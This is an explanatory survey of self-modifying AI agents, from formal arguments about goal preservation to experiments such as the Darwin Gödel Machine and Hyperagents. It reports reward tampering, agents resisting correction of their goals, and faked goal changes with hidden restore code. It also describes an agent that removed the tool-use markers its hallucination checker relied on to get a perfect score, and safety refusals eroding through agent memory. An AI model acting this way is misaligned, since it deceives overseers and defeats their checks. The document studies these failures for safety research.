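A self-modifying agent can trust a successor without proving that its reasoning is sound, as people do with colleagues, surgeons and new versions of software. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and favor the versions that score best on programming tests. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for these agents because they do not require proofs.

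Even a proof would not give certainty about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that "logical certainty is an illusion", because an agent that relies on proofs must still make assumptions about which environments are likely.

Ordinary confidence may not be enough for a system that rewrites itself very many times. If each of a billion rewrites independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous mistake, the system would make about a thousand such mistakes. For a 90% chance of making none, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in ten billion. Establishing that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about thirty billion trials of each rewrite without a failure.

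Tests of a successor may also reveal little about what that successor will create. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's test scores and its potential for further self-improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that, if nothing restricts the updates, no amount of testing at the first step can guarantee anything about later improvement. The proof compares two cases with the same language model, starting agent, tests and first successor. The successor can go on to solve another task in one case, but no later change makes any difference in the other. Nothing measured at the first step can distinguish them. This example is about missed improvements, but it undermines the idea that a good first successor is evidence that later ones will be good.

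These points show that evidence has limits, but not that proofs within T would do better. Hardware faults and false axioms could easily be more common than one in ten billion. The argument from a billion rewrites also assumes that each rewrite puts the whole system at risk, which depends on what the system is allowed to change.

A comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes avoiding the obstacle by assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, with an AI above it that could still become very powerful. The commenter accepts that the obstacle matters for a system that rewrites everything. With a fixed level, people could verify just once the part that approves changes, as they could with the operating system whose updates leave the replacement mechanism alone. The system could not then improve that part.

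## Would a system that can rewrite its goals keep them?

The Löbian obstacle arises even when parent and successor share a goal. But a system that can rewrite all its own code can also rewrite the part that holds its goal, so its successor can reason flawlessly and still work towards a different goal. A well-known argument predicts, however, that the system will usually leave its goal unchanged.

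### Judging a new goal by the old one

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, put the argument forward in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). It has five premises:

1. The system has a goal and takes whichever action it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Changing the goal is one of the actions it can take.
3. The system can predict that it will pursue the new goal after the change.
4. It judges this prediction by the goal it has now.
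5. Pursuing the new goal would do less for the present goal than continuing to pursue the present one.

If all five are true, the system rejects the change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that might acquire the goal of burning books through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. The change would be a disaster by the agent's present goal, so the agent has good reason to guard against it. The argument applies equally to harmful goals, because none of the premises requires the goal to be good.

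Omohundro thinks it would be hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves. If designers gave an agent a revulsion to editing its own code, it might build a second agent to do the editing. It might also write an interpreter, run its programs on that, and edit those programs instead.

He lists three exceptions to the fifth premise. A utility function can refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment that its stored utility function has the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent might also add a desire for revenge, then reveal it to deter attackers. He considers the first two unlikely.

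### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. At each step, their agent takes an ordinary action and also chooses either its next utility function or its next policy, the rule that selects its actions. The utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and later steps count for less:

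> value = expected total of: score now + γ × next score + γ² × the score after that + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. The paper compares three kinds of value function, which differ in how they treat the future:

| Type of agent | Utility function that scores a future step | Policy the agent expects to follow then |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have by then | either its present or its future policy, with the same result |
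| Ignorant | its present one | its present policy |
| Realistic | its present one | the policy it will have by then |

Their example is a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text. It discovers a bug that lets it instead send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose that good play scores an average of 0.6 per move on the old function, and that γ is 0.9. After the rewrite, every move is as good as any other to the agent, so it plays carelessly and averages 0.1 on the old function. It has already chosen a good move for the present turn. The three agents value their options like this:

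| | Never rewrite | Rewrite now |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Never rewriting gives a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + ... = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. The hedonistic agent makes the change because it expects a score of 1 at every step after a rewrite, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible.

The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent to rewriting itself. It may do so by accident, and would then get 1.5 instead of the 6 it expected. The realistic agent foresees that it would play carelessly after the rewrite, and judges that play by the old function. It counts 0.6 for the present move and 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 for all later moves. The total is only 1.5, so it refuses to rewrite itself.

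### The theorem for realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues proved that these results hold generally. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant function is always an optimal plan. An ignorant agent gives two plans the same value if they differ only in a rewrite. For a realistic agent, the theorem is:

> Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here h is everything that has happened up to time t, π₁ is the original policy, and πₜ is the policy after any rewrites. Q₁ is the realistic value of an action according to the original utility function. No matter how often the agent has rewritten itself, its next action is as good by that function as the one its original policy would have chosen.

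The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The original policy is optimal according to the realistic value function.
- The agent knows what each rewrite will do to its later behaviour.
- Neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions about the environment depend on the rewrites themselves.

The proof goes one step at a time. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so adopting a policy that would act badly after some observation would lower its expected score. An agent that has acted optimally so far therefore won't adopt such a policy. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

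Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result also holds for ignorant agents, which are indifferent to self-modification and so leave themselves unchanged if they require a gain. Their own theorem holds however a realistic agent breaks ties. Such an agent can still install faster code that behaves the same way, and its designers need not penalise self-modification.

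However, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. It may also remove its own habit of trying unfamiliar actions, because trying them usually lowers the expected score.

If the agent cannot prevent a change of goal, it will plan around it. A comment on a forum post by Heinisch, *Universal agents and utility functions*, describes an agent that chooses A or B twice. Between the two choices, another program changes its utility function in a way the agent can predict:

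| Choices | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent starts with A, expecting to choose A again and score 10. After the change it chooses B, so it scores −1 by its original function. A realistic agent predicts that it will choose B after the change, so it starts with B and scores 1. A hedonistic agent starts with A because it will score the result with the new function, which gives it 10.

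### Faking the evidence

Protecting the utility function does not protect the information the function uses. In the chess example, the original function returns the reward the chess program reports. Suppose the agent could make that program report a win after every move, starting with the next one. This would be worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 under the original function, compared with 6 for honest play. A realistic agent would therefore refuse to rewrite its utility function but would tamper with the chess program.

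*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses an imaginary "delusion box" to study this kind of tampering. The box lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. The paper considers four agents with unlimited computing power. One maximises reward, one pursues a goal defined by its observations, one tries to predict its observations, and one tries to learn as much as possible about its environment.

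The first three agents use the box. The reward-maximising agent sets its reward to 1, the goal-seeking agent produces the observations that count as success, and the predictor feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting reason to use the box, because it would learn nothing about the outside world from observations it made up.

The reward-maximising agent can start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 / (2 − r). For an average reward of 0.6, that threshold is about 71%.

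Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. In their simplest case, the code can be only the original program, which sets the box to report a reward of 1, or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0. The agent therefore gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so an optimal agent of this kind behaves just like one whose only aim is to preserve its code. It keeps its utility function but stops doing the work its designers wanted.

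The two researchers present these results as "statements" with supporting arguments, not as theorems. The equivalence applies to an agent that already knows how its environment works, though they expect a learning agent to eventually behave similarly. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring described the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent is offered maximal utility if it permanently becomes a simpleton. Heinisch works out that an agent that judges everything by its final utility function always accepts. An agent that scores each step with the function it has at that step accepts if the later gains outweigh the immediate loss. A commenter's version of the agent keeps judging by its present function and refuses, as the realistic agent does.

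### Agents without a settled goal

Many programs have no single utility function for judging a rewrite. Omohundro expects advanced systems to acquire one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. A self-improving system would have reason to remove such a loop before anyone exploited it. But its preferences do not determine which of the three preferences to give up, so the goal it then protects may depend on how it happens to resolve the conflict.

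Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, had no protected standard and could change its own goals and working rules as it searched for discoveries. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, quotes Lenat's account of leaving it running overnight. Eurisko sometimes changed its standards so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning. One of its rules searched for highly rated rules and credited itself with helping to propose them, which earned it a very high rating.

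Lenat's solution was to put the code that judged results where Eurisko could not change it. Yampolskiy thinks this would probably work for early systems, but that a superintelligent one might break through the protection or get someone else to do so.

Designers may also want an agent's goals to change as it learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that an agent's definition can include changes to its utility function, so the agent does not choose them. But a realistic agent that can modify itself may remove that part of its definition. Suppose a household robot's utility function rewards serving tea, and its designers plan to replace "tea" with "coffee" if the owner complains. Under its current function, the robot should prevent the replacement. If the function instead rewards serving whatever the owner wants, the robot can learn that the owner wants coffee without changing its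 goal.

### Mistakes and limited foresight

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what its rewrites do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. A realistic agent can follow its rule correctly and still accept a harmful rewrite because it predicts the effects wrongly, just as a Gödel machine with false axioms can install a slower program.

A mistake that alters the goal may be harder to undo than one that only makes the agent less capable. The agent's successor judges any repair by the altered goal, so the same reasoning that should have led the agent to keep its original goal now leads the successor to keep the altered one.

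The theorem also requires an optimal policy, which means weighing every possible future. No real agent can do that, and Rice's and Löb's theorems limit what an agent can prove about a successor. An agent with no usable model of its own future choices is much like the ignorant agent, even if its designers intended it to be realistic. Everitt and colleagues treat perfect rationality as a limit that agents may approach as they become more intelligent, which leaves it unclear how well weaker agents would protect their goals.

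*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) questions whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. The paper argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't violate this requirement, because it no longer has that goal.

This matters for claims about all rational agents, but it does not affect the theorem. A realistic agent uses its old function to decide whether to rewrite, and by that function the rewrite loses 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. This loss depends on the agent valuing later steps. If γ were zero, only the present move would count, so both options would be worth 0.6 and the agent would have no reason to protect its goal.

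### When others can see the goal

An agent may serve its current goal better by changing that goal where others can see. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that this usually requires the agent to care how others treat it, and others to be able to observe its utility function at least partly. If they couldn't observe it, the agent could act as if it had the new goal while keeping the old one.

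In one example, two agents negotiate how to split $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly changes its utility function to rank getting less than $80 below getting nothing will probably get $80. If both agents make this change, neither gets anything.

Suppose two unmodified agents would split the money evenly, and an unmodified agent would accept $20 from a modified one. If a fraction p of the other agents have modified themselves, an agent can expect 80 × (1 − p) dollars if it does the same and 50 × (1 − p) + 20 × p dollars if it doesn't. Modifying itself earns the agent more as long as p is below 60%.

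Weakness may also pressure a system to change its goals. According to *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a goal that promotes a marketer's products. A defeated system might avoid destruction by accepting new goals that preserve some of its old ones.

A series of such bargains can reverse the original goal, even if each is an improvement by the goal the agent has at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants only paperclips and forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks. To gain each other's trust, both adopt a function that gives half weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. With some illustrative numbers, the choice looks like this:

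| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Original score | Score after the alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Adopt the third agent's goal | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The former paperclip maximiser chooses 100 over 30 and ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by making the first change only on the condition that it would never accept a later change that was worse by its original function.

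Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than any other to have little reason to change its goals. But they think an agent competing to survive among many comparable agents might give up almost all of its original utility function. Even then, agents would often prefer to fake the change, perhaps by hiding code that would later restore the old goal. Other agents would know this and demand evidence that was hard to fake, which makes bargains to change goals less valuable.

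### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

An agent can keep its utility function unchanged and still make itself worse at learning how to satisfy it. Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin call this the utility–learning tension in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025). A rewrite that raises utility on current evidence may remove the conditions that let the agent learn reliably from more evidence.

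A learner chooses a rule from a family of possible rules. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of examples that rules in the family can label "plus" or "minus" in every possible way. Suppose each example is a point on a line, and a rule labels it by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 1 change sign at most once, so they can label two points in any way but cannot label three points plus, minus, plus. In general, polynomials of degree up to d have a VC dimension of d + 1.

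Now suppose the agent may raise the degree by one whenever this improves its fit. Given twenty different points labelled by coin tosses, it can reach degree 19 and match every label, but it will still be right only about half the time on new points.

A learner with enough examples should become nearly as accurate as the best rule available, whatever the source of the data. Under the main theorem, a self-modifying agent is guaranteed to do this if and only if all the rules it could reach through its own rewrites, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family of rules separately is not enough, because a family with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, yet infinitely many such families together can contain a rule for every labelling.

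The researchers propose accepting a rewrite only if it meets two conditions. It must reduce the error on a separate set of examples by more than chance could explain plus a margin τ, and the new family of rules must lie within a limited collection chosen in advance. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of rewrites. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable is 10% and τ is two percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten rewrites.

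Like the gate of the Statistical Gödel Machine, these gates must either stay out of the agent's reach or allow only changes to themselves that preserve the same limit. The researchers acknowledge that this leads to a regress, since each gate needs another to protect it, and they do not claim to have solved it.

The theorem is about worst cases. Large neural networks often learn well even though guarantees of this kind would not predict it, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still perform well on its actual tasks. The theorem also assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true of an agent acting in the world. The proof that an agent will pursue unlimited flexibility assumes a utility function that rewards flexibility itself. Without such a reward, the agent may still make itself too flexible, but the theorem does not show that it will.

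*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety training. Human ratings, written principles and tests for bad behaviour all give an agent a limited number of corrections, from which it has to generalise to new situations. If its rewrites make it too flexible, it may accept and satisfy every correction without behaving any better elsewhere. Everitt's realistic agent, by contrast, resists correction because correction would change its goal.

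## What happens when AI agents rewrite their own code?

Programs that edited their own methods existed long before language models. Lenat's Eurisko stored its rules in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one rule could rewrite another or itself. Eurisko helped Lenat win a national war-game tournament in 1981, but one of its rules inflated its own rating, and Lenat had to protect the code that rated the rules.

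Today's self-modifying agents use a language model to propose and write the changes. Most edit only their scaffold, not the model's weights. Like Eurisko after Lenat's repair, they depend on a judge they are not supposed to be able to change.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these systems. The original Gödel machine would change its code only after proving that the change would help. Zhang and colleagues think such proofs are impossible in practice for an agent built on a language model. A new testing tool, for example, may help the model or confuse it, and the only way to find out is to try it. Their system therefore tests each change on programming tasks.

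It starts with a single, deliberately simple agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, which can only show or overwrite a whole file at once. The system then goes through 80 rounds, each of which works like this:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from its archive, which holds every working agent produced so far.
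2. **Diagnose.** Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software team.
3. **Edit.** The parent makes the requested change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
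5. **Keep or discard.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

On one benchmark, only 51.3% of the children could still edit code. The rest had broken themselves and went no further.

The choice of parent is random, but the odds depend on a weight:

> weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

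The first factor is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for agents that the system has not yet tried much. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Another agent solves 30% but has no children, so its weight is 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, and the system is slightly more likely to choose the second agent.

This gives poor agents a chance to have good descendants. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. Another important ancestor switched from overwriting whole files to using a command that replaces one exact passage with another. The command fails if the passage is missing or appears more than once. Later agents began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

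### Scores, controls and cost

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one by changing the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. The researchers also ran three reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered:

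| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about self-modification. In that version, the agent that makes the edits never improves, yet SWE-bench scores still rise by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full run. Most of the gain therefore comes from trying many changes to a scaffold and keeping the useful ones. Letting improved agents do the editing accounts for at most the other 11 points. Even that figure is uncertain, because the full run had the same number of rounds but cost about $22,000 in model use, while the versions in the third and last rows cost about $10,000 each.

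The archive seems to matter more. Without it, one bad edit becomes the basis for everything that follows, and the system makes almost no progress.

The Polyglot scores in the table come from a small part of the benchmark. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of the tasks, up from 14.2%. Some drop is expected when researchers pick the winner by its score on a few dozen tasks, because the winner was probably lucky. But luck does not explain the whole gain, since three separate runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

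The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. It produced an agent about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, but not as good as the leading commercial agents.

### Always building on the best agent

A month earlier, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) described a simpler loop with no separate diagnosis step. The best agent so far reviews the archive of earlier agents and their results, proposes an improvement and implements it.

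"Best" here includes speed and cost. Each agent gets a score, U, for its work on a task:

> U = 0.5 × success + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

Half of an agent's score depends on the share of tasks it solves, a quarter on low cost, and a quarter on speed. Costs above $10 count as $10, times above 300 seconds count as 300, and an agent that runs out of time loses half its score. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks at an average of $2 and 120 seconds each scores 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. One that solves 60% at $4 and 180 seconds scores 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the loop continues from the first agent even though it solves fewer tasks.

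Success on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total. The last four agents scored 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. With only 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by seven points, but the fall to 27% probably means an edit did some harm.

Robeyns and colleagues point out that their five-minute limit lowered the early scores. Much of the initial improvement came from faster file editing, which would matter less in a test without such a tight limit.

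They also found it hard to get original ideas from the model. Early proposals shaped later ones, so a run whose first proposals focused on something minor, such as keeping copies of open files, tended to produce more variations on it. A failed edit stayed in the archive as an example of what to avoid, but the loop had already spent resources on the edit and a full round of tests.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

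Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's own score and its potential for further improvement, and designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine in response. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine evaluates each agent by the combined performance of its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The researchers took the idea of a clade from the biologist Julian Huxley.

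Here is a simplified example with 60 tasks per agent:

| | Agent's own score | Scores of its two children | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 20 and 22 | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Agent B | 24 | 33 and 36 | 93 of 180 (52%) |

A rule based on each agent's own score would prefer A to B as a parent. The clade rule prefers B.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of how productive each clade will be is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The real system can only estimate this from the descendants it has already built and tested. The estimate provides little information about an agent with no children, and it cannot predict what a clade might produce much later.

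### Editing the part that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the prompt used to get a diagnosis from o1 never changes, and people wrote it specifically for programming. This is less of a handicap for a programming agent than it would be for one that writes poetry, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program that can edit both. The part that makes the changes starts with little more than a one-line instruction to modify any of the code.

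On programming, the result was close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. In the median of five runs, the system's score on 50 Polyglot tasks rose from 14% to 34%. The researchers then had the system work on two other jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot.

| | Papers judged correctly | Robot score |
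|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as published | 0% | 0 |
| The same, with a diagnosis prompt rewritten for these jobs | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with a fixed change-making part | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 63% | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0% on the papers, worse than chance, because its answers were not in the required format. Part of the rise to 71% therefore came from learning that format. The difference between Hyperagents and the version with the rewritten prompt is not statistically significant. The experiment does show that the system could adapt itself, whereas people had to adapt its predecessor.

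In the robot test, agents that had practised writing reward functions for walking had to write one for a new task, getting the robot's body as high off the ground as possible. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand still and stretch. The Hyperagents versions almost always wrote reward functions that made it jump instead.

Some agents also built tools to manage their own improvement, including a record of past scores and a file of notes. In one run, an edit made the paper reviewer too lenient. The next version accepted 94% of papers and judged only 52% correctly. The agent wrote in its notes that the previous edit had overcorrected, then gave its reviewer explicit grounds for rejection.

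In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents reinvented a standard method that gives extra credit to options that have been tried only a few times. The average test score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

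Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The researchers say that their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

### Edits to running code and to weights

The four systems described so far each produce a complete successor and test it before it can become a parent. Others change themselves while they work, which leaves little time for checks. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent uses monkey patching (replacing a program's functions in memory as it runs), and Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools in the middle of a task.

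A model's weights are harder to edit than a scaffold, because nobody can open a file of billions of numbers and see which ones to change. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method that avoids this problem by having the model write its own training material. Given a passage, the model lists things that follow from it. A short round of training on the list then adjusts the weights, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it again.

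An outer loop rewards the model for writing lists that lead to better answers. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers. Adding the model's own material raised this to 47.0% after two rounds of the outer loop, slightly more than with material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But as the model trained on successive passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. A scaffold edit can also have unwanted effects, but someone can reverse it by deleting a few lines.

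| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | its scaffold | model, diagnosis prompt, tests, rules for the archive and parents |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | its scaffold, including its overseer | model, scoring formula, rule that the best agent makes the next edit |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | its scaffold | model, tests, rule for rating clades |
| Hyperagents | its scaffold, including the part that makes changes | model, tests, number of rounds, choice of parent (except in one trial) |
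| SEAL | its weights, through training material it writes | training method, test questions |

Every system in the table has a level that stays fixed, and that level includes most of what decides which changes count as improvements. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the evaluator out of the agents' reach partly for safety and partly to prevent cheating. The fixed model also limits what a better scaffold can achieve.

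### How much of the gain carries over?

An agent could raise its score by learning the quirks of one benchmark or one model. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) therefore counts an agent as self-evolving only if it keeps its changes, uses them in later work and does better than its earlier version under comparable conditions.

For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues took the best agents from their two main runs and gave them different models or a different benchmark:

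| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

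The researchers conclude that the improvements are general. The top three rows support that, but the bottom two hardly do. On Polyglot, the evolved agent raised the score by 16.5 points with o3-mini, the model it had evolved with, but by little more than one point with either Claude model.

Much of the jump from 19.0% to 59.5% may come from removing an obstacle in the starting scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did no better in that scaffold, which evidently limited it, perhaps because of the clumsy file tool. An agent that started with good tools would have less to gain.

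Robeyns and colleagues found something similar on tests of mathematics and science. Their agent used o3-mini for hard reasoning, and that model alone scored 87% on one test and 79% on the other. The full agent started at an average of 76% and hardly improved. The researchers suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent added to itself interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

Gains can still carry over to a stronger model. Wang and colleagues evolved an agent with GPT-5 mini and then ran it with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks. The agent matched the best human-designed agents whose results were officially checked.

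Hyperagents offers evidence about a different kind of transfer, in which the skill of making improvements carries over to a new job. The researchers took agents that had evolved on papers and robots and had them build a grader for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In each case, the change-making part stayed fixed and had 50 rounds:

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
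|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Only the part that does the task | 10 points |
| Only the part that makes changes | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is the clearest evidence from any of these systems that an agent has become better at improving agents. As with the papers, though, the graders started at zero because of their output format. The transferred agents also provided mainly a head start, and their advantage shrank when the change-making part could keep improving and had 200 rounds. Runs that started from scratch then reached 61% accuracy and runs that started from the transferred agents reached 64%, which is not a significant difference.

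In February 2026, OpenAI said that the SWE-bench Verified benchmark had lost its value, according to the research group Epoch AI (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the hidden tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, so a score of 50% is hard to interpret. Comparisons between an agent and its ancestor are less affected, because both ran on the same model, which had seen the same problems in training. But part of a better scaffold's gain might still come from helping the model use a solution it had seen.

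Another possible leak in the Darwin Gödel Machine was that o1 had access to the hidden tests for the failed task when it wrote its diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes and found no stored solutions.

### A perfect score for removing the markers

The same researchers also used the machine to work on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given a very long text, the model sometimes wrote out results from a tool it had not used. In one case it listed six tests as passed, with timings, although it had not run any.

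To measure faked tool use, the researchers had the scaffold add markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own output, the model was imitating a tool. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for not faking results and a second point if it also used real tools throughout, so a perfect average was 2.

In 150 rounds, the system produced two promising agents. One scored 1.67 and had made real progress, partly by detecting and deleting invented results. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent, because it had removed the code that wrote the markers the checker looked for. The model still faked tool results as before, but the checker could no longer detect them.

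The researchers had told the agent in its prompt not to change the markers, and had hidden the checking code from it. The agent cheated this way more often when they left the checking code visible. Hiding the code did not prevent the cheating entirely, because the checker relied on evidence from the scaffold, which the agent could edit.

The edit looks harmless. A comment in the new code describes it as recording tool use in a "structured format" instead of text markers, which a programmer might do to tidy the code. The code doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the checker. The system selects by score, so it would have rewarded the edit either way.

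An attacker could exploit this dependence on the test. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) shows that such agents can learn to write insecure code from poisoned benchmarks.

### Safety that declines without an attack

Self-modifying agents can also become less safe when nobody is attacking them and no test is being gamed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution. The paper examines agents whose weights, memory, tools or workflow change, and reports problems with each kind of change.

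In one study, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a large Chinese model, at first refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code. After it had built up a memory of notes from its ordinary programming work, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The model's weights did not change, but the notes in the agent's memory could work as instructions, and notes about completing tasks probably encouraged the agent to complete harmful ones too. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules increased refusals, but not to their original level.

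Another of their examples is a customer-service agent that learns from ratings. Customers who get refunds tend to leave good ratings, so the agent may start offering refunds nobody asked for. As with the missing markers, the agent does well on the measure it receives but badly on what its owner cares about.

The benchmarks that drove the coding agents described here measured programming, so none of them would have caught a fall in refusals. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests that each new agent must pass before it can make the next edit. This would help with the problems the tests cover, though agents could learn to game those tests as well.

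### The researchers' safeguards

All the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep a program from affecting the rest of the computer, and each run had a time limit. The archive recorded every edit, so the researchers could trace where a change came from. They found no sign of malicious behaviour in the main runs, but the code's download page carries a warning that programs written by the agents "may still behave destructively" because of the model's limited ability or alignment.

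Hyperagents used similar sandboxes with no general internet access. The researchers also kept the final test tasks from the agents and published their logs. They acknowledge that withholding these tasks prevents agents from seeing the answers but does not stop them from gaming the tests they practise on.

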